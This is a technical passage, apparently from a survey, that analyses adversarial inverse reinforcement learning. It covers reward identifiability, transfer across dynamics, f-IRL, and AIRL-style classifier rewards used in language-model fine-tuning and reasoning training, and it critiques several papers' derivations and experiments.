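In the original fork, f_θ has the same values whether it is stored as a table of states and actions or computed from the next state. In a new environment where action a leads to B, the table still gives log 0.75 to a, while the next-state version gives log 0.75 to any move into A. With the next-state version, the h terms act as ordinary shaping in the new environment, which doesn't change the optimal policy. Removing h before reusing the reward is therefore unnecessary, as long as the new environment supplies the next states.

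All of this assumes that training has converged. Before that, f_θ also contains the log of the state ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s). Restricting g to states offers no protection, because the ratio depends only on the state and g can absorb all of it. If the discriminator is optimal but the learner hasn't matched the expert, the fork gives:

| Learner's probability of a | g(A) − g(B) | Probability of a after retraining on g |
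|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.648 | 0.964 |
| 0.75 (matches the expert) | 0.549 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | −0.549 | 0.250 |

A learner that picks action A slightly too often produces a reward that prefers action B. The learner's behaviour is still close to the expert's, so a good imitation score is weak evidence about the reward.

### Rewards that survive a change of dynamics

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which a reward learned in one environment is disentangled for all dynamics. The true reward and the learned reward must both depend only on the state, and must have the same soft-optimal policy in the training environment. The training environment must also satisfy a "decomposability condition", which requires every state to be linked to every other.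 Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The proof, in outline, is:

1. Two rewards r and r' have the same soft-optimal policy only if their soft action values differ by a function of the state, k(s), because a policy depends only on differences between actions.
2. Substituting this into the definition of the soft action value gives r'(s) = r(s) + γE[k(s')] − k(s), for every action.
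3. Neither reward depends on the action, so E[k(s')] can't either. If transitions are deterministic, all the states that s can lead to therefore have the same k.
4. If every state is linked to every other, k is the same everywhere, and r' differs from r by a constant.

Adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy if episodes never end early.

The condition fails, for example, for a chess piece that must move one square up, down, left or right each turn. Every move changes the colour of the square, so squares are linked only to others of the same colour. Adding the same amount to the reward of every white square would not change the piece's behaviour. Allowing the piece to stay where it is would link the two colours. Fu and colleagues suggest adding such self-transitions to an environment whose states can all reach one another.

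Step 3 works only for deterministic transitions, but the theorem doesn't state that assumption. Suppose there are two states and every action leads to either of them with probability ½. The states are linked, but all actions have the same effect, so the soft-optimal policy is uniform for every state-only reward and can't be used to identify the true one. For random transitions, the proof needs a stronger condition: if, in each state, the expected value of a function k at the next state is the same for every action, then k must be constant.

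Theorem 5.2 is a converse: a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove it with a three-state example much like the swapped fork. From S, action a leads to A and b to B, and both states lead back to S. The true reward makes A good and B bad. Moving that reward onto the actions, +1 for a and −1 for b, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But if a and b then swap destinations, an agent optimising the action reward still chooses a, which now leads to B.

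The theorem holds for rewards that depend on the state and action. In an environment where all actions have the same consequences, a true state-only reward makes them equally good, so the learned reward must give them equal values too. As stated, the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is false for those. Adding γh(s') − h(s) to the true reward keeps the optimal policy the same under all dynamics, but the result isn't state-only. The correct conclusion is that the reward must be state-only up to shaping, which fits the table above.

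### What AIRL can recover in the fork

A third theorem applies these ideas to AIRL, assuming deterministic transitions. At convergence f_θ equals the soft advantage, which for a state-only reward is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where r is the true reward and V is the soft value function. AIRL parameterises f_θ as g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). If these two expressions agree on every possible transition and all states are linked, then g equals r and h equals V, each up to a constant.

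In the fork, f_θ must be zero at A and B, where the expert has no choice. Each of these states leads back to itself, so g(A) = h(A)/3 and g(B) = h(B)/3. At s0, the two actions give

g(s0) + (2/3)h(A) − h(s0) = log 0.75

g(s0) + (2/3)h(B) − h(s0) = log 0.25

Subtracting one from the other gives h(A) − h(B) = 1.648, and so g(A) − g(B) = 0.549, the true difference.

The equations don't determine the reward at s0, however. They contain only g(s0) − h(s0), so any value of g(s0) fits if h(s0) changes by the same amount. A and B are linked because s0 leads to both, but no state leads to s0, so it isn't linked to either.

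The missing value has no effect in the original fork, where every episode spends exactly one step in s0, but it does if the new environment adds an action that stays in s0. With the true reward of zero in s0, the soft-optimal policy stays with probability 0.5 at each step. With g(s0) = −1.609, which fits the demonstrations equally well, it stays with probability 0.2. If the expert had been able to stay in s0 during the demonstrations, s0 would have been linked to A and B, and the demonstrations would have determined the value.

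### Later work on identifiability

Two papers by overlapping groups try to replace decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) argue that AIRL recovers a state-only reward, up to a constant, if P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where I is the identity matrix. The second paper calls this condition necessary and sufficient as γ approaches 1.

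The rank condition appears to be neither sufficient nor necessary for recovering the reward. In the two-state example above, P − I has rank 1, as required, but every state-only reward fits the expert's behaviour. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a three-state environment that fails the rank test as an example where AIRL can't recover the reward. Two of the states are absorbing, and the middle one leads to all three with equal probability. If those three moves are separate deterministic actions, the middle state links all three states, and the reward is identifiable by Theorem 5.1.

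The error comes from averaging the equation in step 2 of the proof over the expert's actions. Averaging discards the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately, which is what identified k. The averaged equation is then solved with r' − r set to zero, which assumes the result to be proved.

Zhang and colleagues show that large random matrices almost always meet the rank condition. They draw each row of P from a flat distribution and prove that exactly one singular value of P − I is zero while the others approach 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave the same result. They conclude that failures to transfer come from the reinforcement learning algorithm and not from AIRL. But their model lets nearly every state lead to nearly every other in one step, whereas a robot can only move to nearby states. Even if every real environment met the rank condition, that wouldn't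 show that rewards transfer.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more restrictive result, extending the known ambiguity to continuous states and actions. With fixed dynamics and a fixed starting distribution, behaviour identifies a reward only up to shaping and up to changes on events of probability zero. An expert with an entropy bonus tries every action available in the states it can reach, so these events are mostly ones that the training environment makes impossible, and some of them may be possible in a new environment.

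Observing experts in several environments can narrow the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that two experts with the same reward but different dynamics can be enough, if the dynamics satisfy a rank condition and the experts' policies are known exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that such conditions no longer guarantee transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. It also provides an algorithm with guarantees for learning from several experts' demonstrations.

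In a very slippery fork, small estimation errors can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a leads to A with probability 0.51 and b leads to A with probability 0.49. An expert who values A and B equally picks a half the time. If the demonstrations happen to suggest 0.52, the inferred g(A) − g(B) is about 4.0 instead of zero. A policy trained on that reward in the ordinary fork would pick a 98 per cent of the time. The reward is identifiable in principle, but the choice of action barely affects the outcome in the training environment, so the demonstrations provide little information about the reward.

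*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the dynamics in which to request each new demonstration, to learn a transferable reward from as few demonstrations as possible. The choice matters because each environment identifies the reward only up to its own subspace of alternatives, and a reward transfers only to dynamics whose identifiable subspace overlaps enough with the original one. The paper presents its algorithms as the first of this kind with guarantees on the number of demonstrations.

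The assumption that the reward depends only on the state is also restrictive. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that economic models rarely satisfy it, because utility usually depends on the action. For example, a shopper's spending depends on whether they buy. If g can depend on the action, it can compensate for any choice of h, so the split between g and h is no longer unique and AIRL cannot separate the reward from the shaping.

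*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps an action-dependent reward but ties the shaping term to empowerment, a measure of the agent's influence over what happens next. This selects one split between reward and shaping, but the selected reward is the true one only if empowerment matches the expert's soft value function up to a constant, and there's no general reason to expect that.

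### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in a single state and zero elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered that reward up to a constant, while the state-action version learned a shaped advantage. They then drew a new transition matrix and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, but the state-action reward barely beat a uniform random policy, as one would expect from copying old action probabilities into an environment where the actions have new effects.

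The transitions in this test were random, so Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply directly. Identification still works because comparing four actions in each of 16 states gives 48 equations for k, which rule out everything but constants in a typical random environment. But AIRL's state-only form should fit random transitions imperfectly, as in the slippery fork of the previous section. Fu and colleagues show the match in a colour plot without reporting a numerical error, so the size of any misfit is unclear.

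They also ran two harder tests with simulated physics. In the maze test, a point mass learns to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall, and in the new maze it has to go round the right. In the ant test, a four-legged robot learns to run, and then two of its front legs shrink and stop working. Fu and colleagues report these average returns over five runs:

| Method | State-only reward? | Maze | Disabled ant |
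|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory discriminator | No | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory discriminator | Yes | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | No | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | Yes | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's old policy, reused | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL nearly matches training on the true reward. State-action AIRL scores −31.2, about the same as the −29.9 of GAIL's old policy, and follows the old path into the wall. This closely matches what the analysis of log π_E predicts.

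The ant result is more mixed. The state-only reward produced a new gait, in which the ant turns to face forwards and crawls on its hind legs. No other imitation method moved the ant forwards, but the return with the state-only reward was only 41 per cent of what TRPO achieved with the true reward. The trajectory discriminator's scores show that a state-only restriction isn't enough by itself, because that method hadn't learned the original task well either.

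The forgetting that led Fu and colleagues to keep samples from earlier rounds also makes final rewards hard to optimise from scratch. A new policy starts by visiting states that the latest policy had learned to avoid, where the reward may no longer provide useful guidance.

### A rival that learns a fixed reward by design

Ni and colleagues' f-IRL separates the reward from the density ratio. It keeps a state-only reward r_θ(s) and repeats three steps:

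1. Train a policy on r_θ plus entropy, starting from the previous policy.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the states of the expert and the policy, to estimate the ratio u(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s).
3. Use this ratio to adjust r_θ, so that the policy it produces moves closer to the expert.

For an f-divergence with generator φ, an entropy weight α and episodes of T steps, the gradient in the last step is

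∇L = (1/(αT)) × Cov( Σₜ [φ(u) − uφ'(u)], Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) )

with the covariance taken over the policy's trajectories. The expression in square brackets is minus the adversarial reward derived earlier, which for the reverse KL is log u up to a constant. Gradient descent therefore raises r_θ in states that are common on trajectories with a high total log ratio. In AIRL the log ratio becomes part of the learned function. In f-IRL it only indicates how to change the reward, and when the state distributions match, it is zero and r_θ stops changing.

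In the fork, f-IRL would raise the reward of A relative to B until the policy trained on that reward picks a with probability 0.75. If the policy already picked a with probability 0.9, the method would lower the reward of A, but it wouldn't use the mismatch itself as an estimate of the expert's preference. If training stops early, r_θ still describes the policy it produces, and one can measure how far that policy is from the expert.

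The design doesn't remove the ambiguity in the demonstrations. Every trajectory visits s0 exactly once, so the reward at s0 has zero covariance with anything, and f-IRL would leave it at its initial value. Ni and colleagues base their claim of disentangled rewards on Theorem 5.1, so the claim depends on that theorem's assumptions. The theorem also requires the learned reward to produce the expert's policy, whereas f-IRL only matches the expert's state distribution, which different policies can share. Their gradient also uses a trajectory formula that is correct only for deterministic environments, as did the original derivation of AIRL.

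Ni and colleagues also used f-IRL for a task unrelated to the demonstrations. A point mass in a 6-by-6 room receives a reward of 1 for reaching a small region in the far corner, or 0.1 for reaching either of two nearer corners. Soft actor-critic (SAC) alone always converged to the 0.1 reward. They then learned a reward for spreading out evenly over the room and added it as a shaping term, which let SAC reach the far corner under a wider range of settings.

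### Retraining from scratch

The most direct test of a learned reward is to discard the policy and train a new one. Ni and colleagues did this with SAC, after learning rewards from one demonstration on each of four simulated robots. The table shows returns as fractions of the expert's:

| Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL's own policy | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
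| Retrained on AIRL's reward | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |
| Retrained on maximum-likelihood reward | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Retrained on f-IRL's reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

AIRL was left out of three retraining tests because its original policies had already failed. On HalfCheetah, retraining with AIRL's reward didn't reproduce even the weak policy it had been trained with. More demonstrations didn't help, and with 16, AIRL's own scores were unchanged to two decimal places.

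Ni and colleagues also repeated the disabled-ant test, reporting 141.1 for f-IRL, 145.5 for maximum likelihood and 130.3 for AIRL. They say in an appendix that they copied the AIRL figure from Fu and colleagues because they couldn't match it in their own run. The two groups used different policy optimisers, and Ni and colleagues don't know how many demonstrations the original used. For their own runs, they give the number as 16 in one place and 32 in another. With set-ups this different, the 11-point gap between f-IRL and AIRL is no evidence that f-IRL's reward transfers better.

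The same table mistakenly gives Fu and colleagues' maze result, −29.9, for GAIL's old policy on the ant. Their ant result was −58.8, so the old policy still fails. In a separate table, f-IRL reaches 232.5 with up to 50 demonstrations, but this is the best run, while Fu and colleagues reported averages.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results from AIRL in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With SAC as the optimiser and several policy updates for each discriminator update, AIRL came close to expert performance on Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Ni and colleagues' version had scored between 0 and 0.19 on three of these robots. The expert data may explain part of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues stored a million steps, whereas Ni and colleagues used at most 16 trajectories.

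The transfer tests used five pairs of environments, three with altered mazes and two with altered ants, one of which had legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, even though SAC had imitated well. Rewards learned with PPO transferred well, provided that SAC trained the new policy. In all five cases, this combination performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. It also worked with rewards saved at six points late in training, which suggests that the reward had stabilised, something the state-ratio problem would otherwise prevent.

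Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They argue that SAC's entropy bonus leaves γα times the expected log π at the next state in the reward, and that this term depends on the expert's policy. But their theorem assumes an expert that maximises reward without entropy. If such an expert has one best action per state, log π is zero for that action and the extra term vanishes. AIRL's reward also contains −log π, so PPO, like SAC, trains with an entropy bonus.

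The later paper by Zhang and colleagues reports what appear to be the same five comparisons but attributes the problem to the variance of importance weights, which correct for data from older policies. Standard SAC doesn't use these weights. A simpler possibility is that old samples distort f_θ when the discriminator's formula contains the current policy, as Orsini and colleagues' results suggested. An entropy weight that is too high could also contribute. Neither paper separates these causes.

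Their algorithm also gives the new learner the whole logit instead of g. If the log π in that logit still comes from the old policy, the reward favours actions the old policy avoided. In the swapped fork, with SAC's bonus set to 1, the new policy would choose A with odds of 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The error happens to help here, but it wouldn't always.

### A flawed objective or poor optimisation?

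Poor optimisation explains a lot of the failures. AIRL with SAC failed on Hopper in one paper and nearly matched the expert in another. Ni and colleagues' settings may have been particularly unfavourable. They stored up to a million old steps on the three robots where AIRL scored almost nothing, but only 10,000 on HalfCheetah, where it did slightly better. They also set SAC's entropy weight to 1. If their reward included −log π, as in the published algorithm, the total entropy weight was 2, and the learner would have aimed for a more random policy than the expert's.

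But AIRL's objective makes such problems worse. Maximum likelihood and f-IRL also used SAC, with the same demonstrations, and their rewards worked. Those methods trained the policy for ten episodes before each reward update, while AIRL alternated between policy and discriminator updates every 1,000 steps. More policy training per round might have helped AIRL, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. Yet in the fork, full policy updates overshoot even with an exact discriminator. AIRL's reward is correct where training should end, but the discriminator's loss doesn't keep it close to correct before then.

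When there are only a few actions, one can detect the mismatch by summing exp f_θ(s,a) over the actions in a state. If the discriminator is optimal for the current policy, this sum is the state ratio, which should be 1 once training has converged. In the fork, with the learner at 0.5, the sum is 1.5 at A and 0.5 at B, so it is clearly too early to save the reward.

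## The same objective in language-model training

Developers often have good example answers for a language model but no reliable way to score new ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that a program can check answers for only a limited subset of tasks. Several groups have therefore trained language models with AIRL-style classifiers. Text generation settles some disputes about what such training optimises, but it can make AIRL's double counting much worse.

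### Text as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) treats this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition deterministically appends that token to the text, and a finished text is an absorbing state.

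Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the probability of reaching a state is the probability of its prompt times the probabilities of the tokens written so far. The expert and the policy answer the same prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels in the state ratio:

log[ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_π(sₜ)] = the sum over k < t of [log π_E(yₖ|sₖ) − log π(yₖ|sₖ)]

Here yₖ is the k-th token and sₖ is everything before it. Adding log π_E(yₜ|sₜ) gives the optimal learned function f\*. The logit is the same sum extended to k = t, so it scores the whole text up to and including token t.

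The reverse KL over whole answers is a sum of per-token divergences, averaged over the policy's own answers:

KL over answers = the average of Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ) || π_E(·|sₜ))

The KL over state-action pairs gives earlier tokens more weight. In an answer of T tokens, the term for the t-th token has weight (T − t + 1)/T, because every later prefix also contains that token.

### A two-token example

Suppose the prompt is "How was the film?", and the answer is "Quite" or "Very" followed by "good" or "bad". The expert picks "Quite" with probability 0.75 and then "good" with probability 0.8. The policy picks each word with probability 0.5.

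| Token | Log state ratio | Logit | f\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quite" | 0 | 0.405 | −0.288 |
| "Very" | 0 | −0.693 | −1.386 |
| "good" after "Quite" | 0.405 | 0.875 | 0.182 |
| "bad" after "Quite" | 0.405 | −0.511 | −1.204 |
| "good" after "Very" | −0.693 | −0.223 | −0.916 |
| "bad" after "Very" | −0.693 | −1.609 | −2.303 |

The logit of the last token is the log ratio for the complete answer. For example, "Quite good" has probability 0.6 under the expert and 0.25 under the policy, so the logit of its last token is log(0.6/0.25) = 0.875. The reverse KL is 0.144 for the first token and 0.223 for the second, which gives 0.144 + 0.223 = 0.367 over answers and 0.144 + 0.223/2 = 0.255 over pairs.

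The choice of first token affects both logits, just as the choice in the fork affected the rewards at A and B. Without discounting, a full policy update moves the probability of "Quite" from 0.5 to 0.9, past the expert's 0.75. After the discriminator retrains, the next full update moves the probability back to 0.5, and it keeps alternating between 0.5 and 0.9. The overshoot is worse in longer answers. If a policy differs from the expert only in the first of T tokens, each full update multiplies the error in that token's log odds by −(T − 1), which is −499 for a 500-token answer.

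A classifier that scores only complete answers avoids this problem. The whole answer is then one action and the prompt is the only state, so one full update recovers the expert, as in the left-right example. A token-level classifier can also avoid the double counting if each token's reward is the change in the logit, because the changes add up to the logit of the complete answer.

### Which disputes remain

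Deterministic transitions remove one objection to the maximum-likelihood account, that its formula for trajectory probabilities is wrong when outcomes are random.

The choice between matching states, state-action pairs and trajectories also matters less, because a finished text records every action. A policy that matches the distribution of finished texts therefore matches the distributions of states and pairs too. A language model can also match an expert with a hidden plan, like the one who tossed a coin at the start of each episode, because next-token probabilities can express any distribution over texts.

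The direction of the KL still matters when the model can't match the expert, and a token-level discriminator still overshoots. Restricting the reward to states doesn't separate it from AIRL's shaping term. The next state contains the action, so the shaping term can represent any function of state and action and can't be told apart from the reward using demonstrations. This ambiguity is less serious than in robotics because appending a token always has the same effect, so reusing a reward means applying it to new prompts or another model.

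### Fine-tuning as forward KL, adversarial training as reverse KL

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict each token of the example answers. This is behavioural cloning applied to text, so it minimises the forward KL over answers. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) makes this connection and links adversarial training on demonstrations to minimising the reverse KL. In that adversarial training, the policy's reward is the same logit as in AIRL, but a plain classifier computes it.

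Their appendix repeats the reverse KL derivation for state-action pairs, but with reversed signs. Equation 31 sets the minimum of the KL equal to −max E_π[log ρ_π − log ρ_E]. The average inside is the KL itself, so this would maximise the divergence. The correct line is

min KL(ρ_π || ρ_E) = −max E_π[log ρ_E − log ρ_π]

Equation 32, the optimal classifier, is right. Substituting it into the corrected line gives the policy's objective:

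maximise E_π[log D − log(1 − D)]

Equation 33 has "min" where it needs "max". Taken literally, it would train the model in the example to answer "Very bad", which has the lowest logit. The main text's derivation for whole answers makes the first slip but ends with the correct maximum. Sun's earlier note has the wrong sign in both versions. The errors don't affect the conclusion that adversarial training reduces the reverse KL.

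In their experiments, Sun and van der Schaar avoided repeated adversarial updates by training one classifier to separate the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's. With an optimal classifier, the reward is log π_SFT − log π_initial. This objective differs from matching the demonstrator because it favours moving further in the direction that fine-tuning moved the model.

They left the demonstrations out because GPT-4 wrote them, and a classifier could recognise GPT-4's style without learning anything about quality. They tested this by sampling N answers from the fine-tuned model, keeping the one with the highest reward, and scoring it with a separate harmlessness model. As N rose from 2 to 50, the score rose from 1.90 to 2.33 with their classifier, but fell from 1.69 to 1.33 with a classifier that separated GPT-4's answers from the initial model's. The language model was GPT-2,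 which is small and now very old, but the problem is general because a density ratio includes every difference between two writers, whether or not it affects quality.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gets a reward from SFT without a classifier. The log probabilities of a soft-optimal policy are a shaped version of its reward. Used directly as a reward, without an entropy bonus, they favour short answers, because every extra token adds a negative number. Li and colleagues therefore subtract from them the log probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. Further training with this difference as the reward improved on SFT for all four base models they tested. Their theory has a gap, because the proof that SFT learns a reward assumes no extra reward regularisation, while the bound on the reward's error requires a strongly convex regulariser.

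### Classifiers that score reasoning

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, use AIRL's published discriminator with one reasoning step as the action. The policy's reward is the logit, weighted equally with a reward for correct final answers. The reference solutions come from the model itself, filtered for correctness. By Bayes' rule, if the references and the negatives come from the same policy, the optimal logit for a partial solution is

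log P(correct | steps so far) − log P(correct)

If the model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of the time after a good first step, that step's logit is log 2. The state ratio causes a lot of trouble elsewhere, but here a search algorithm can use it to identify promising partial solutions. In practice the references come from a buffer that includes older policies' solutions, so the formula is approximate.

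The discriminator's π term makes f_θ harder to learn when an action is a whole step of many tokens. For example, if each token in a 50-token step has probability 0.5, the step's log probability is −34.7, which f_θ has to cancel accurately.

AIRL-S raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, from 48.9 to 57.5 on eight maths, science and coding benchmarks. An equal mix of the two rewards worked better than either alone. The result doesn't show that demonstrations are enough, because both the references and half of the objective depend on checking answers.

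Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) introduce R-AIRL in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method rewards the policy with the clipped logit of a plain token classifier. The classifier's positive examples are expert solutions and any policy solutions that reach the expert's answer. Its negative examples are the policy's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberate errors. Because the classifier separates good reasoning from bad rather than expert from policy, training the policy on the optimal logit no longer minimises the reverse KL to the expert.

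This change mattered a great deal. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 31 per cent without the answer-matching rule and 56 per cent with it. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for larger models:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| R-AIRL, last token scored | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| R-AIRL, every 15th token scored | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
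| R-AIRL, every token scored | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| Reward for correct answers | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

Fanconi and colleagues think scoring every token gave poor results because of the classifier's errors. Double counting may also contribute, since averaging cumulative logits gives early tokens extra weight. On two other benchmarks the gains were smaller, and SFT beat every version of R-AIRL with Llama3.1-8B.

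The cumulative logit also shows up in their error tests, where the reward drops sharply at the first mistake and later tokens are still penalised. The largest single drop was within seven tokens of a planted error in up to 86.1 per cent of cases, compared with about 56 per cent by chance.

### Rewarding the probability instead of the logit

Many language models now reason at length before answering, but the demonstrations often contain only answers. AIRL's discriminator would need to sum an answer's probability over every chain of reasoning that could produce it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that this sum is impractical to compute, so methods for this setting use classifiers without a π term.

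In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a second language model to judge final answers. The policy's only reward is D, the judge's probability that an answer came from the expert. They chose D over its logit because training was more stable. They cite a result that, with an optimal judge, maximising this reward minimises the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, the sum of (p − q)²/(p + q), where p and q are the expert's and the policy's answer probabilities.

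That result has the same gap as the derivation of FAIRL. The average of D equals ½ minus a quarter of the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, but the judge stays fixed during a policy update. By the general formula for rewards, uφ'(u) − φ(u), a small step on D therefore reduces KL(expert || midpoint) rather than the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, whose gradient corresponds to a reward of D². The mistake does little harm compared with FAIRL's, because D and D² both increase as an answer becomes more typical of the expert.

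Bou and colleagues matched the results of training with a correctness checker in three tasks, including four-digit multiplication, when they used a capable enough judge. On a programming task, a 32-billion-parameter judge led to better results than the checker, though after longer training.

Cai and colleagues start from the maximum-likelihood gradient, with a KL penalty towards a reference model in place of the entropy bonus. They then use a critic's probability as the reward and train the critic to classify as many answers correctly as possible. Against a fixed policy, the best such critic always outputs 0 or 1, and its score measures total variation distance. The objective used in practice therefore differs from the maximum-likelihood objective they started with.

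Once the policy matches the expert, this critic does no better than chance, so Cai and colleagues replaced it with one that compares an expert answer with a policy answer and can rate them a tie. Their method was more accurate than the best baseline without a checker, by 13.7 points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 points on general maths problems.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses another language model as the expert and trains a classifier to separate the teacher's responses from a student's. A 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on one automatically scored chat benchmark. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward in this method depends on which student responses serve as negatives, and adds persistent comparisons to stabilise the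 reward.

If the teacher's token probabilities are available, no classifier is necessary. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the per-token reverse KL as a reward in that case, because there is no learned scorer for the student to exploit. The student can still copy the teacher's mistakes, and the method fails if the two models split text into different tokens.

### Reusing the reward

So far, most reuse of the learned reward is reranking, which means sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Sun and van der Schaar observe that AIRL's and GAIL's rewards rank answers in the same order, so the choice between them doesn't affect reranking when each answer gets a single score.

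Fanconi and colleagues used their rewards to pick the best of 16 solutions, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the model that had trained worst, at 38.4 per cent accuracy. Reranking solutions from a separate fine-tuned model with these rewards also helped in all 18 combinations of task and reward model. Jin and colleagues used their reward to pick from 64 solutions by each of four models, and it did better on average than rewards trained on labelled steps. Reranking solutions from their own policy raised its average score on three maths tests from 55.3 to 61.3.

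Neither group reports the stricter test of discarding the policy and training a new one on the saved reward. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) explains what this test would require, though for flow-matching models rather than language models. If training starts from a base model and penalises the KL divergence from it with weight 1, the reward that produces the expert's distribution is the log ratio of expert to base. A classifier trained to distinguish expert samples from the base model's samples estimates this log ratio. AIRL's final classifier instead compares the expert with the final policy, so at convergence its logit is zero, and a new policy trained on that logit would stay at the base model.

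A reward saved partway through training gives a result in between. In the two-token example, suppose the base model picks "Quite" half the time, and someone saves a whole-answer classifier when the policy picks it with probability 0.7. A new policy trained from the base model on the classifier's logit would pick "Quite" with probability 0.56, not 0.75. A smaller KL penalty exaggerates any preference in the logit. With a weight of 0.001, the value Jin and colleagues used, the new policy would give the highest-scoring answer almost every time.
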